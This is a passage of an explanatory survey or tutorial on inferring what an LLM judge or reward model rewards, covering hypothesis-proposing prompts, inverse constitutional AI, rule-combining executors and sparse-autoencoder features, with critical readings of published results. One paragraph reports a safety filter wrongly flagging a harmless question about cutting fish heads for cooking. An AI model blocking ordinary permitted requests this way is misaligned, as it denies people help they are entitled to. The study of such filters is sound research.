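Researchers must also decide whether to show the labels to the proposer, though the annotator should never see them. If the proposer sees which text won, it can concentrate on differences that go with winning, but it can also simply praise the winners as clearer or more helpful. Without the labels, it can only list differences, so the list will be longer and contain more irrelevant entries. Researchers then have more candidates to test and need a stricter threshold for each. But the proposer can't have fitted its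 list to the labels, so checking the list on the same pairs is no longer circular. Held-out pairs are still necessary to find out whether a criterion works for other prompts. VibeCheck tells its proposer which model wrote each answer but not which answer the user preferred. Hiding the labels seems most worthwhile when judgement pairs are scarce or the first lists consist mostly of praise.

Stating a goal in the prompt makes the list more relevant. In the 2023 study, three of the researchers rated hypotheses without knowing which came from prompts with a goal. They rated 79% of the hypotheses from those prompts as fully relevant, against 52% of the rest. A goal for a study of a judge might be "We want to know which features of layout and wording affect the choice, and we already know about errors of fact." But a goal also narrows the search, as a predefined list does. A prompt asking for differences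 in tone would not have revealed triple spacing, so some prompts should have no goal.

Some researchers also put sample hypotheses in the prompt. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of hypothesis discovery, describes a biomedical study in which giving the model more worked examples made its hypotheses correct more often but less novel. For a first round, novelty probably matters more, because later checks will remove the incorrect hypotheses.

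### Wording a candidate

An annotator has to mark a criterion on hundreds of texts, and a rewriter later has to add or remove the property and nothing else. Both need a statement about one text that is either true or false. Here is an invented prompt that asks for such statements:

> Below are eight pairs of answers to household questions. In each pair, a judge preferred answer P to answer Q. List up to five properties that the P answers tend to have and the Q answers tend to lack. Write each property on its own line, as a short statement that a stranger could mark true or false after reading only one answer. Do not mention P, Q, the judge or overall quality.

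A bad output would be:

> The P answers are clearer and better organised than the Q answers, with a more helpful and professional tone.

A good one would be:

> Sets out the method in numbered steps.
>
> Gives an amount for at least one ingredient.
>
> States how long to wait.

The bad output has almost every common fault. It combines two criteria, so if the annotator says yes, no one will know whether the answer was organised or professional. GPT-3 produced a similar completion in the 2022 study, "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". To prevent this, Zhong and colleagues banned the word "group" and cut the completion off at the first comma or full stop, which is crude but seems to have worked.

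"Clearer" is also vague. Two annotators may disagree about which answer is clearer, and a rewriter told to make an answer clearer might shorten sentences, add headings or cut a paragraph. Dunlap and colleagues list "content quality" as an example of a bad axis in their merging prompt, on the grounds that no one can say what high quality means. "Helpful" is worse because it nearly restates the verdict, so it will predict the judge's choices well without explaining them.

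Finally, a bad output may compare the groups, as in "better organised than the Q answers", which can't describe a single answer. In the 2023 study, GPT-3 rewrote such comparisons automatically, turning "is more likely to include slang or colloquial terms" into "includes slang or colloquial terms". Other comparisons are harder to spot. Given reviews of two airlines, the system proposed "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful", which could only be true of reviews of American Airlines, however unfriendly the other airline's staff were. The equivalent mistake in a study of a judge is to name the model that wrote most of the winning answers.

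Statements about a single text can miss differences of degree. If one answer has nine numbered steps and the other has three, "sets out the method in numbered steps" is true of both, so the pair provides no evidence about that criterion. The researcher can add a threshold ("has more than five steps") or keep the comparison and count the steps with a program. Programs are also better at such checks. The 2022 verifier, a model with 11 billion parameters, was less reliable at detecting a hyperlink than a simple rule would have been.

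A plain statement can turn out to be ambiguous when someone applies it. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "mentions people", which could be judged true or false of "I woke up this morning." The cheapest way to find such problems is to mark twenty texts by hand before paying an annotator to mark thousands.

The prompt above covers only the winners, so it will miss properties that the judge dislikes. Zhou and colleagues found that their hypotheses about hotel reviews were mostly one-sided too, describing either the genuine reviews or the fake ones. The 2023 study addressed this by running the whole process again with the two groups swapped. For the kettle answers, the second run might yield "wishes the reader luck".

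### Merging duplicates

Many prompts produce many versions of the same idea. VibeCheck converts each axis into a vector that represents its meaning, groups similar vectors, and has GPT-4o delete the repeats, but some remain. In a comparison of human and ChatGPT answers, three of its ten final axes described ChatGPT's answers as longer and more informative, more thorough and detailed, and more comprehensive, respectively. Leftover duplicates use up the testing budget and make a list look more varied than it is.

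Merging too much does more harm. In its last merging prompt, VibeCheck also asks whether texts that score high on one axis would nearly always score high on another. That makes sense for a short summary of two models, but for a judge it would merge "sets out the method in numbered steps" with "is longer than 150 words" whenever the two usually occur together. These are rival explanations that the causal test is meant to separate, so researchers should merge criteria only when they mean the same thing. When two versions differ in breadth, the narrower one is usually easier to change in a rewrite.

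### Familiar criteria

A language model can produce a respectable list of criteria without looking at the pairs, because its training data includes a great deal about what makes writing good. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society*. They collected 5,000 answers from o3-mini about what makes one scientific paper appear stronger than another, without showing it any papers. Then they showed it 50 pairs of papers at a time, in which human reviewers had scored one paper clearly higher than the other, and asked for five hypotheses each time. After each round, they drew the next 50 pairs from those that no hypothesis had yet explained.

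In the first round, the model mostly repeated what it had said without data, such as that stronger papers have more theoretical rigour. In later rounds, it proposed hypotheses about storytelling and how a paper places itself in the literature. The five hypotheses that gained most from the data rose from 15% of the model's attention to 61%, while the five that lost most fell from 68% to 17%.

A simple control is to ask the proposer the same question before showing it any pairs, then mark every later candidate that also appeared in that first answer. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) uses a similar control, running HypoGeniC and two simpler methods with and without examples. A marked candidate may still be correct, since many judges do like lists, but its appearance in the output is no evidence that the pairs suggested it.

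Checking against data catches familiar criteria that are wrong. HypoGeniC's proposers suggested that clear, straightforward headlines get more clicks, but these hypotheses had relatively low accuracy in training. This agrees with earlier research in which easier reading was associated with fewer clicks. Checking can't recover a criterion that no one proposed. In the comparison of human and ChatGPT answers, VibeCheck found most of the ten differences that human readers had reported, but not that ChatGPT may make up facts. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to the proposer, GPT-4o, which probably also makes up facts. When the judge and the proposer come from the same company, it is worth adding a proposer from another company, or a person who reads thirty pairs.

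### Letting a model confirm its own criteria

Bao and colleagues also had the model check its hypotheses. For each of 5,000 pairs, the model judged whether the higher-scoring paper was better in the way the hypothesis described, and three weighted votes decided the answer. After four rounds, 20 hypotheses explained 97% of the pairs.

This figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because a pair counted as explained if any one of the 20 hypotheses fitted it. If 20 unrelated hypotheses each fitted a random 16% of pairs, together they would also reach 97%. Similar hindsight raised HypoGeniC's average accuracy on headline pairs from 62%, when the method had to choose a hypothesis without seeing the answer, to 84%, when Zhou and colleagues picked the best one for each pair after seeing it. The question was also leading, because it named the direction that would confirm the hypothesis, and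 a "no" could mean either that the papers were equal or that the lower-scoring one was better. It would be fairer to hide the scores and ask the model which paper has more of the property, with "neither" as an option, so that researchers could count how often it was wrong.

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's explanations against the judge's behaviour. The judges are two safety filters, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, which label single texts rather than pairs as harmful or harmless. For each text, a language model suggests reasons for both verdicts. A separate tool, LIME, varies the words of the text to estimate which ones influenced the filter, and another model discards any reason that those words don't support. One filter wrongly flagged the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish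 I am cooking?" The resulting explanation was that the text is harmful because it mentions cutting off heads, despite the culinary context.

The researchers then condense thousands of these explanations into a general policy. They group similar reasons, have a model suggest common labels for each group, and keep the one that follows from the most reasons in that group. This produces rules such as "harmful if it requests a weapon, despite a fictional setting". On HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, the rules agreed with the two filters on 95% to 98% of texts. But those collections consist of harmful requests, so the single rule "always harmful" would probably do about as well. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, the rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 74% of texts and with LlamaGuard on 60%. People also struggled to use the rules. Eighteen participants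 tried to predict one filter's verdicts on ten prompts, and those who had seen the rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who had seen a simpler word-based explanation.

The "despite" clause is the part most worth borrowing for judgement pairs. An explanation of the kettle verdict might be that the judge preferred the first answer because it has numbered steps, despite its being longer. When "has numbered steps" appears after "despite" in explanations of other pairs, the judge rejected the answer with the steps. Those are the pairs to give the proposer in the next round.

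## Compressing judgements into a list of principles

A proposer that reads a few hundred pairs can easily return a thousand candidate criteria, too many for a readable account of what a judge rewards. Inverse constitutional AI, the method of Findeis and colleagues, instead looks for a short list of principles, usually five, that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible.

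The name refers to constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. In that method, developers write a list of principles (the constitution), and a language model judges answers by it. The inverse problem starts from the judgements and looks for the constitution:

$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n$$

Here $c$ is a list of principles, $|c|$ is its length, $p_o$ stands for the original choices, and $p_M(c)$ for the choices a language model $M$ makes when its prompt contains the list. Agreement is the share of pairs on which these choices match. Agreement on held-out pairs is the list's reconstruction accuracy, with $M$ as the executor. The limit $n$ forces compression, because without it the list could contain a separate principle for every pair.

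### The five steps

First, a language model generates candidate rules. It reads one pair at a time, with the preferred text marked, and suggests rules of at most ten words that begin "Select the response that". Each pair goes through two prompts. One asks for likely rules in general, and the other tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad texts, which produces rules such as "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". Findeis and colleagues added the second prompt because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds of rule.

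Next, the researchers convert the principles into vectors, as VibeCheck does with its axes, and group them into a fixed number of clusters. Third, they randomly choose one principle to keep from each cluster. Fourth, an annotator reads each pair with a batch of principles and marks whether each principle selects the first text, selects the second or does not apply.

The last step is to filter. The researchers drop principles that are wrong more often than right and those that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. They rank the others by the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect ones, and keep the top $n$. For $N$ pairs, a principle with coverage $u$ and accuracy $a$ has a net score of

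$$N\,u\,(2a-1)$$

Scoring principles this way favours broad ones. On 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a principle favouring numbered lists had 45.5% coverage and 62.3% accuracy, for a net score of about 572. A principle favouring overly lengthy answers had a lower accuracy of 57.1%, but its 97.1% coverage gave it a higher net score of about 705. A criterion on which the texts differ in only 5% of pairs can't make the list, however accurate it is.

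The procedure only approximates the objective. The formula scores a whole list, while the fifth step scores each principle separately, so several versions of one good idea can fill the list. An optional second round of clustering reduces this risk.

Testing and filtering matter most, as they did for the systems in the previous section. When Findeis and colleagues skipped both steps and drew principles at random from the clusters, accuracy fell from 87% to 52% on one synthetic dataset and from 66% to 41% on a dataset of reversed human choices. Showing the proposer five pairs at a time instead of one raised accuracy on two datasets and lowered it on two others.

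### What the lists could reconstruct

Findeis and colleagues began with three synthetic datasets, each containing 30 pairs built from three known rules. The neutral set's rules were preferences about which a model should have no strong opinion, such as cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The agreeable set favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the disagreeable set used the same pairs with the labels reversed.

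The researchers then used human choices. AlpacaEval has 648 pairs, each judged by four people. The researchers wrote lists from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others, once with the real majority choices and once with those choices reversed. They also used the choices of two Chatbot Arena users with different tastes and of two groups of PRISM participants born in different regions. The table compares the choices of a model that has the list with those the same model makes without it, and with the opposite of those it makes without it. The "Tuned reward model" column is for PairRM, a small reward model that the researchers tuned on the same pairs.

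| Data | With the list | No list | No list, choices reversed | Tuned reward model | Tested on new pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, neutral | 87% | 38% | 62% | 100% | No |
| Synthetic, agreeable | 92% | 100% | 0% | 100% | No |
| Synthetic, disagreeable | 84% | 0% | 100% | 100% | No |
| AlpacaEval | 68% | 73% | 28% | 69% | Yes |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 66% | 27% | 72% | 38% | Yes |
| Chatbot Arena, user A | 93% | 83% | – | – | No |
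| Chatbot Arena, user B | 94% | 89% | – | – | No |
| PRISM, group A | 77% | 58% | – | – | No |
| PRISM, group B | 61% | 57% | – | – | No |

The synthetic rows use GPT-3.5-Turbo and the others GPT-4o. All the figures for lists are averages over six runs.

On the real AlpacaEval choices, GPT-4o did slightly better without the list, so the 68% is no evidence for the list. The list could still be right, because a model whose preferences already match people's has little to gain from a description of them.

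The list raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices from 27% to 66%, but this gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o would have reached 72% by choosing as usual and then switching its answer. The lists for this dataset contain principles such as "select the response that contains incorrect or nonsensical logic", and a few of those may be enough to make a model pick the worse text every time. Findeis and colleagues suggest that such principles may elicit an "opposite persona". If so, the wording of the list contributes little. Other models also gained less from the same kind of list. With the best list, Claude 3 Opus went from 24% to 59%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed below 50% on average.

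The neutral synthetic set is more convincing, since neither following the model's tastes nor reversing them comes close to 87%. Findeis and colleagues describe one of the three rules as preferring green T-shirts to blue ones, but the best list, which got 97% of the pairs right, has two principles favouring blue and none favouring green. A third of the pairs were about T-shirts, so a list with that rule backwards could hardly have passed 67%. The labels therefore probably favoured blue, and the method found the rule that was in the data. The method needed more principles than there were rules to do well, since lists of three averaged only 75%, while lists of ten reached 90%.

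I would put little weight on the remaining rows.

User A had judged 12 pairs and user B nine, so the gains amount to about one pair for user A and half a pair for user B. In the PRISM comparison, participants preferred Mistral-7b's answer in all 30 of group A's pairs, so any principle that describes Mistral-7b's style would fit the labels. The lists mostly favoured concise answers, but finding out whether the group wanted concision would also require pairs in which Mistral-7b lost.

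### Better candidates

Several researchers have tried to improve the early steps. Kostolansky (2024), in an MIT thesis also called *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a separate early version that reverses their order, clustering the pairs first and then asking a language model for principles that explain each cluster. Kostolansky reports that this failed to extract a constitution because the clusters followed the topics of the conversations rather than the preferences. For example, two pairs about kettles would end up in the same cluster even if the judge had rewarded numbered steps in one and brevity in the other.

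Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Unlocking Transparent Alignment through Enhanced Inverse Constitutional AI for Principle Extraction*, address the over-specific principles that a proposer writes when it sees only one pair, such as "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce). The random draw in the third step can pick such a principle to represent its cluster. The first version of their method asks for more general principles and keeps the one nearest the centre of each cluster. The second version also groups the pairs before proposing, but by how the two texts differ in content, style or sentiment, which should depend less on the topic. The proposer then reads three similar pairs at a time.

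On 500 pairs whose texts had clearly different quality ratings, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.8% with the first version and 76.2% with the second. On 500 ordinary pairs from a dataset about harmlessness, it stayed between 60.6% and 60.8% with every method. Henneking and Beger also tested a list of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs. It scored 56.6% on the ordinary pairs, only about four points below the extracted lists.

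Adding the numerical ratings to the first version's prompt raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 76.8%. The same improvement is easy to make when the judge is a reward model, because it already produces scores. The proposer can then focus on pairs with a large score gap.

Collecting more explanations per pair might also help, since a text could have been preferred for many reasons. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model play several personas who debate why one text won, then derives principles from their competing rationales. This predicted preferences better on average than earlier principle-based methods on two collections of judgements about creative work, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench. Language models also preferred the resulting constitutions, but that shows only that the principles sound right.

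*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) uses reasons that the annotators wrote down. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and the annotator prefers the longer of two polite requests for clarification. A proposer would probably attribute this choice to the extra detail, but the annotator had found the other answer snarky and dismissive. People preferred the constitution built from such reasons to one from the original method. However, the preferred constitution also contained principles from a survey about how AI should behave, and participants rated it as a set of rules for AI, not as an explanation of the choices. The approach is also hard to apply to judges, because they may not give reasons, and any they do give are unreliable.

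### How the principles combine

All these changes produce better principles, but a list of principles still does not determine a choice. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) makes this its central criticism. Findeis and Mullins worked on both this paper and the original method.

They divide the work among a proposer, which they call the discoverer, an annotator and an executor. The annotator's marks count as votes for the first text, the second text or neither. The executor turns the votes, or the list itself, into one predicted choice. In the original method, the executor is a language model that reads the list and both texts, so nobody can see how it weighs one principle against another.

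Take the two kettle answers again, with three principles. The accuracies are invented.

| Select the response that… | Accuracy on earlier pairs | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| sets out the method in numbered steps | 72% | First answer |
| is shorter | 58% | Second answer |
| ends with a friendly remark | 56% | Second answer |

A majority vote picks the second answer by two to one. A priority rule, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, picks the first. The judge also preferred the first answer, but one example doesn't show that the priority rule is better in general. If the three votes were independent given the judge's choice, the best rule would weight each vote by its log-odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. The principle about numbered steps would get a weight of 0.94. The other two would get 0.32 and 0.24, which add up to 0.56, so the first answer would win. If the two weaker principles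 were each 65% accurate, their weights would add up to 1.24 and the second answer would win, even though the list of principles would read the same.

Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters. They used six language models on each of three datasets of human choices (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena), giving 18 configurations. In each configuration, the same model proposed the principles, annotated the pairs and served as the language model executor. The researchers then chose 30 principles and gave them to five executors. Two of these, a decision tree and boosted trees, learn their rule from the training votes. The decision tree checks one principle after another until it reaches a verdict, while boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees.

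| Executor | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs | Agreement with the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 66.4% | 64.5% | – |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 73.4% |
| Priority rule | 65.2% | 60.1% | 71.0% |
| Boosted trees | 68.8% | 61.3% | 72.8% |
| Single decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 67.3% |

The language model and the majority vote differ by less than four points in accuracy, yet they made different choices on 26.6% of the new pairs. These figures imply that the language model alone was right on about 15.2% of the new pairs and the majority vote alone on about 11.4%, so the language model was right in only about 57% of their disagreements.

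Mathematics partly explains the single tree's poor result. Suppose each of 29 principles votes. The majority isn't certain until 15 votes favor the same text, so every path through the tree must include at least 15 questions. The tree also needs separate paths for the many combinations of votes that produce a majority. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree for $d$ principles, where $d$ is odd, needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A priority rule needs only $2d+1$ endpoints, or 59, because the tree can stop at the first principle that applies.

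Researchers keep trees small to make them readable and to avoid fitting noise. A small tree can use only a few principles for each verdict, so it tends to behave like a priority rule. The single tree's verdicts matched those of the priority rule more often than those of the majority vote (83.6% against 74.7%). This is less of a problem for boosted trees, because adding up many small trees is closer to counting votes.

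### Accuracy that belongs to the executor

The language model may outperform the majority vote because it combines the principles more intelligently, or because it ignores them and picks the text it would have chosen without them. The prompt used by Clifford and colleagues easily allows the second, since it asks "which response is better overall?" in the light of the principles. The original prompt was stricter and told the model to choose at random when no rule applied, though a model may not comply.

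Two results suggest that the executor's own preferences contribute a lot to its accuracy. In all six original lists for AlpacaEval, at least half the principles each applied to no more than 7.4% of the new pairs, yet the language models still scored between 60% and 68%. Their accuracy was also only two points lower on new pairs than on training pairs, while the majority vote's was nine points lower. The majority vote's larger drop is partly due to the selection procedure, which chose the principles that made the vote most accurate on the training pairs. But if the language models had depended heavily on the same list, their accuracy would probably have fallen by more than two points.

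None of the five executors is a language model given no principles, so we can't tell how much of the 64.5% comes from the list. In the earlier AlpacaEval experiment, GPT-4o scored 73% without a list and 68% with one. Reports of reconstruction accuracy with a language model executor should therefore include runs with no list and with an irrelevant list.

These controls matter even more when the choices came from a language model judge. If GPT-4o made the original judgements and also serves as the executor, it can reproduce most of them by judging the pairs again, whatever the list contains. A majority vote, or a regression on the votes, is a safer executor, and a different model should do the annotation.

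A good score doesn't identify a unique list either. On PRISM, lists from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini scored 65.7% and 66.0%. DeepSeek's list favoured answers that express understanding of the user's concern and attend to relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's favoured answers that invite the user to elaborate and give practical advice about cash flow. Clifford and colleagues conclude that very different principles can fit the same data. That is plausible, but each model also applied its own list, so the scores may be close partly because the two models judge answers similarly.

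### Annotators disagree about the votes

A transparent executor removes one hidden influence, but it still depends on the annotator's votes. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six models and had every model apply all 60 to the same pairs. Two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both judged that it did, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which text it favoured. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 73.0%, but its tables show that 73.0% is the figure for the refined principles discussed below.

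When the same model applied the same principles twice, its decisions about whether a principle applied matched 87.0% of the time, and its votes matched 80.5% of the time. Votes therefore differed in 19.5% of cases between two runs of one model, compared with 27.8% between different models. Clifford and colleagues stress the gap between these figures as a sign that models interpret the text differently. The variation within each model seems at least as worrying, since it is more than twice the size of the gap. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average agreement between models, which is about 75% without it.

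The annotator's instructions may make matters worse, because they say to mark a principle as inapplicable only if it "truly cannot apply" and, when uncertain, to choose the text that "fits better overall". An annotator could easily take this as permission to vote for the better text. Its general preferences would then influence every vote, and the majority vote would make the principles look more accurate than they are. For a study of a judge, it is better to allow "neither" freely and to have a second model or a person repeat a sample of the votes.

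### Filtering early and rewriting

Clifford and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, ICAI+, which changes only how the principles are produced. The annotator tries each new candidate on up to 100 training pairs, and the procedure drops it early if it rarely applies or is often wrong. If its accuracy is mediocre, usually between 55% and 65%, the proposer receives some pairs the principle got wrong and some it got right, and rewrites it to fix the errors while keeping the correct judgements. The new version goes back into the pool for testing. This continues until 50 principles have passed.

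With these principles, the language model reached 65.5% accuracy on new pairs and the majority vote 64.6%. The two agreed on 78.4% of pairs, up from 73.4%. The single tree improved from 58.0% to 62.3%. A separate comparison suggests that the rewriting itself helps, because majority votes over ten rewritten principles were more accurate than votes over ten that had only passed the filter. A run also takes fewer language model calls in total, with about 2,000 for discovery and 5,000 for annotation, compared with 100 and 10,000 for the original method.

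However, the comparison probably overstates the improvement from ICAI+. Findeis and colleagues would have dropped any principle that applied to fewer than 10% of the pairs. In 16 of the 18 original lists that Clifford and colleagues tested, at least half the principles fell below that threshold on the training pairs. Restoring that filter might have produced some of the same improvement.

The early filter can also discard good principles. Most runs dropped a candidate as soon as it had more than four votes and an accuracy below 55%. A principle with a true accuracy of 65% has about a 24% chance of getting at most two of its first five votes right, and it faces further checks if it survives. Researchers should wait for 20 or 30 votes when they can.

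Even with the refined principles, the language model and the majority vote disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs. Agreement between annotator models on the direction of votes hardly changed, from 72.2% to 73.0%, and agreement on whether a principle applies fell from 82.8% to 80.9%. Both figures should have risen if rewriting had made the principles much clearer.

Executors may also agree better because many refined principles come close to restating the verdict. One selects the response with "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". Thirty such principles would all tend to favor the better text, so it would hardly matter how an executor combined them. They would also be as hard to test by rewriting as "clearer" or "helpful".

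## Finding features first and describing them afterwards

The methods described so far begin by asking a language model for written descriptions, so their candidates are limited to properties that the model detects in a handful of texts and includes in its answer. Researchers can instead first search thousands of pairs for numerical directions along which the two texts repeatedly differ, and then ask a language model to name each direction.

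Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) developed this approach, which they called HypotheSAEs, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They used it to predict outcomes from texts, such as star ratings from restaurant reviews. Movva and colleagues adapted it to pairs of judged texts in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, which first appeared in October 2025.

### Text embeddings

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The OpenAI model that Movva and colleagues use turns any answer, long or short, into 1,536 numbers. A computer can compare such lists far faster than a language model can process the texts. But a person can't interpret the lists, because a property such as politeness or the use of numbered steps affects many numbers, each of which also reflects many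 other properties.

For a judgement pair, the researchers subtract one embedding from the other:

$$e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$$

Much of what the two texts share, such as the subject of kettles, cancels out in $e_\Delta$. If the first text has numbered steps and the second doesn't, $e_\Delta$ should shift in roughly the same direction as it does for other pairs with that contrast. Swapping the texts reverses the direction.

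### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate layer. In a sparse autoencoder, only a few of the numbers in that layer, called features, can differ from zero for any one input. Simplified slightly, the version for judgement pairs computes

$$z = \text{keep}\big(W e_\Delta + b\big), \qquad \hat e_\Delta = V z + c$$

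The matrix $W$ and the offsets $b$ give each of 32 features a value, and "keep" sets all but the strongest values to zero. The matrix $V$ holds one direction of 1,536 numbers per feature. The network multiplies each direction by its feature's value, then adds the results and an offset $c$ to get a reconstruction $\hat e_\Delta$. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the squared distance between $e_\Delta$ and $\hat e_\Delta$. Training never uses the judge's labels, so the features capture measurable preferences regardless of what the judge likes.

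In an invented example, the kettle pair might have a value of +2.1 on feature 7, −0.8 on feature 19 and zero on nearly all the others. If feature 7 turns out to represent numbered steps and feature 19 a friendly closing remark, the positive value means the first answer has the steps, and the negative value means the second has the remark.

Without the limit on active features, the network could spread every property over all 32 numbers, much as the embedding does. With only about four active features per pair, it usually reconstructs pairs best by giving each common difference its own feature. Many sparse autoencoders, including the one in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), get this effect by penalizing the total size of the features. Movva and colleagues instead fix the average number of active features at four, so a pair that differs in many ways can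 use more. They also allow negative values, because without them the network learned many properties twice, once for each text.

Features match a property that people have a word for fairly often, though nothing guarantees it. On average across seven datasets, 19.6 of the 32 features passed a test of whether a description fitted them. With principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, only 4.9 of 32 components passed. Each component typically has a nonzero value for every pair, so it tends to mix several properties.

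The number of features is a matter of judgement. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Ye and colleagues, 2024) used up to 9,216 for scientific abstracts. Movva and colleagues chose 32 because larger numbers produced more duplicates and didn't improve predictions. On Community Alignment, however, increasing the number from 32 to 128 raised the count of distinct, describable features from 24 to 72. A researcher who wants candidates for a causal test, and can merge duplicates, may well prefer 128.

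### Putting a feature into words

To describe a feature, Movva and colleagues take five pairs whose values for that feature are in the top 5% and ask GPT-5 which property distinguishes the first text from the second in every pair. The prompt bans comparatives such as "more" and vague praise such as "is helpful". They repeat this with different samples until they have five candidate descriptions.

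An annotator, GPT-5-mini, then tests each description on 300 other pairs for which the feature isn't zero. It marks +1 if the description fits the first text better, −1 if it fits the second better and 0 if it fits neither. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity of the five, and discard the feature if that correlation isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction.

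This test is easy to pass. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and a description with that fidelity accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the feature. The average fidelity was 0.33, which corresponds to about 11%. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since a mark with three possible values can't follow every change in a continuous number. But a description that passes may cover only part of what activates the feature. Movva and colleagues treat descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values.

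Fidelity matters because researchers select a feature for its predictive power, but only its description can go into a rewriter's instructions. The HypotheSAEs paper gives a bound on how much predictive power can be lost in between. Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature is active on a text and $\hat Z$ be 1 when the description is true of it. Let $S$ be the size of the difference in average outcome between texts where the indicator is 1 and texts where it is 0. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

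$$S(\hat Z)\ \ge\ S(Z)-\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min\big(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\ \Pr[Z=0]\big)}$$

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description on which the feature is active, and recall is the share of texts with an active feature that fit the description. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of texts, and those texts win 70% of the time while the others win 45%, a difference of 25 points. If precision and recall are both 95%, the win rate of texts that fit the description must be at least 19 points higher than that of texts that don't. If both are 80%, the minimum difference falls to about 3 points. These are worst cases, and most descriptions will do better, but a loosely fitting description can lose nearly all of the difference in win rate found for its feature.

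Movva and colleagues showed this on restaurant reviews. They wrote ten descriptions for each of 20 features and compared the most faithful with the least faithful. Together, the most faithful descriptions explained 76% of the variance in star ratings on new reviews, compared with 61% for the least faithful. For one feature, the best description, about disputes over billing or refunds, alone explained 10% of the variance, while the worst, about the management responding to a complaint, explained 0.3%.

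### Which features predict the choice

The labels come in at the third step. For each feature $j$, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{first text wins}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability, $z_j$ is the feature's value and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. If $\beta_j$ is clearly different from zero, the feature predicts the choice even after allowing for length. To make the effect easier to read, the researchers also estimate how much the win rate changes, with length held constant, when the feature is positive and not negative. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 points, and refusing the user's request lowered it by 31.

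To find out how much of people's choices the features capture together, the researchers used all 32 to predict the label and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives the first text a higher chance of winning in a random pair where the first text won than in a random pair where the second text won. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

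Averaged over five datasets, the features scored 0.672. A reward model fine-tuned on the same kind of data, as an estimate of the best achievable result, scored 0.766. A regression on all 1,536 numbers of the embedding difference averaged 0.703, so about two thirds of the gap between the features and the reward model existed before the sparse autoencoder compressed the embeddings. The gap varied widely between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, the features nearly matched the reward model, at 0.700 against 0.716, but they scored 0.587 against 0.789 on HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices between more and less helpful or harmless answers.

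The AUC of 0.672 was measured using the features' numerical values, and the written criteria might do worse. The HypotheSAEs experiments replaced those values with the marks of an annotator applying the written descriptions. Predictions of the speaker's party from congressional speeches were no worse, but on restaurant reviews, the share of variance explained fell by six points. A causal test needs figures based on the annotator's marks, because the rewriter will also work from the descriptions.

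Movva and colleagues also compared the features with reasons that some Community Alignment annotators had written. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, GPT-5 found that at least one of the pair's four active features matched the annotator's reason. With four random inactive features, the rate was 33.3%. The features therefore pick out differences that people notice. But GPT-5 was instructed to ignore direction when matching, so "does not discuss AI" would match the reason of an annotator who enjoyed the discussion of AI. The result therefore can't show that the method correctly identified which text in a pair anyone would prefer. The match rate for inactive features also suggests that GPT-5 accepted fairly loose matches.

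### The case of sustainability

On Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options had a win rate 34 points lower, one of the largest effects in the dataset. The pairs suggest that annotators may have disliked these answers because they raised sustainability when the user hadn't asked about it. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The winning answer suggested a black tuxedo, while the losing one said that sustainability should be at the forefront and recommended renting or thrift shopping. Another user, a beginner, wanted to build a website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of having one. A general dislike of environmentalism seems less likely, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

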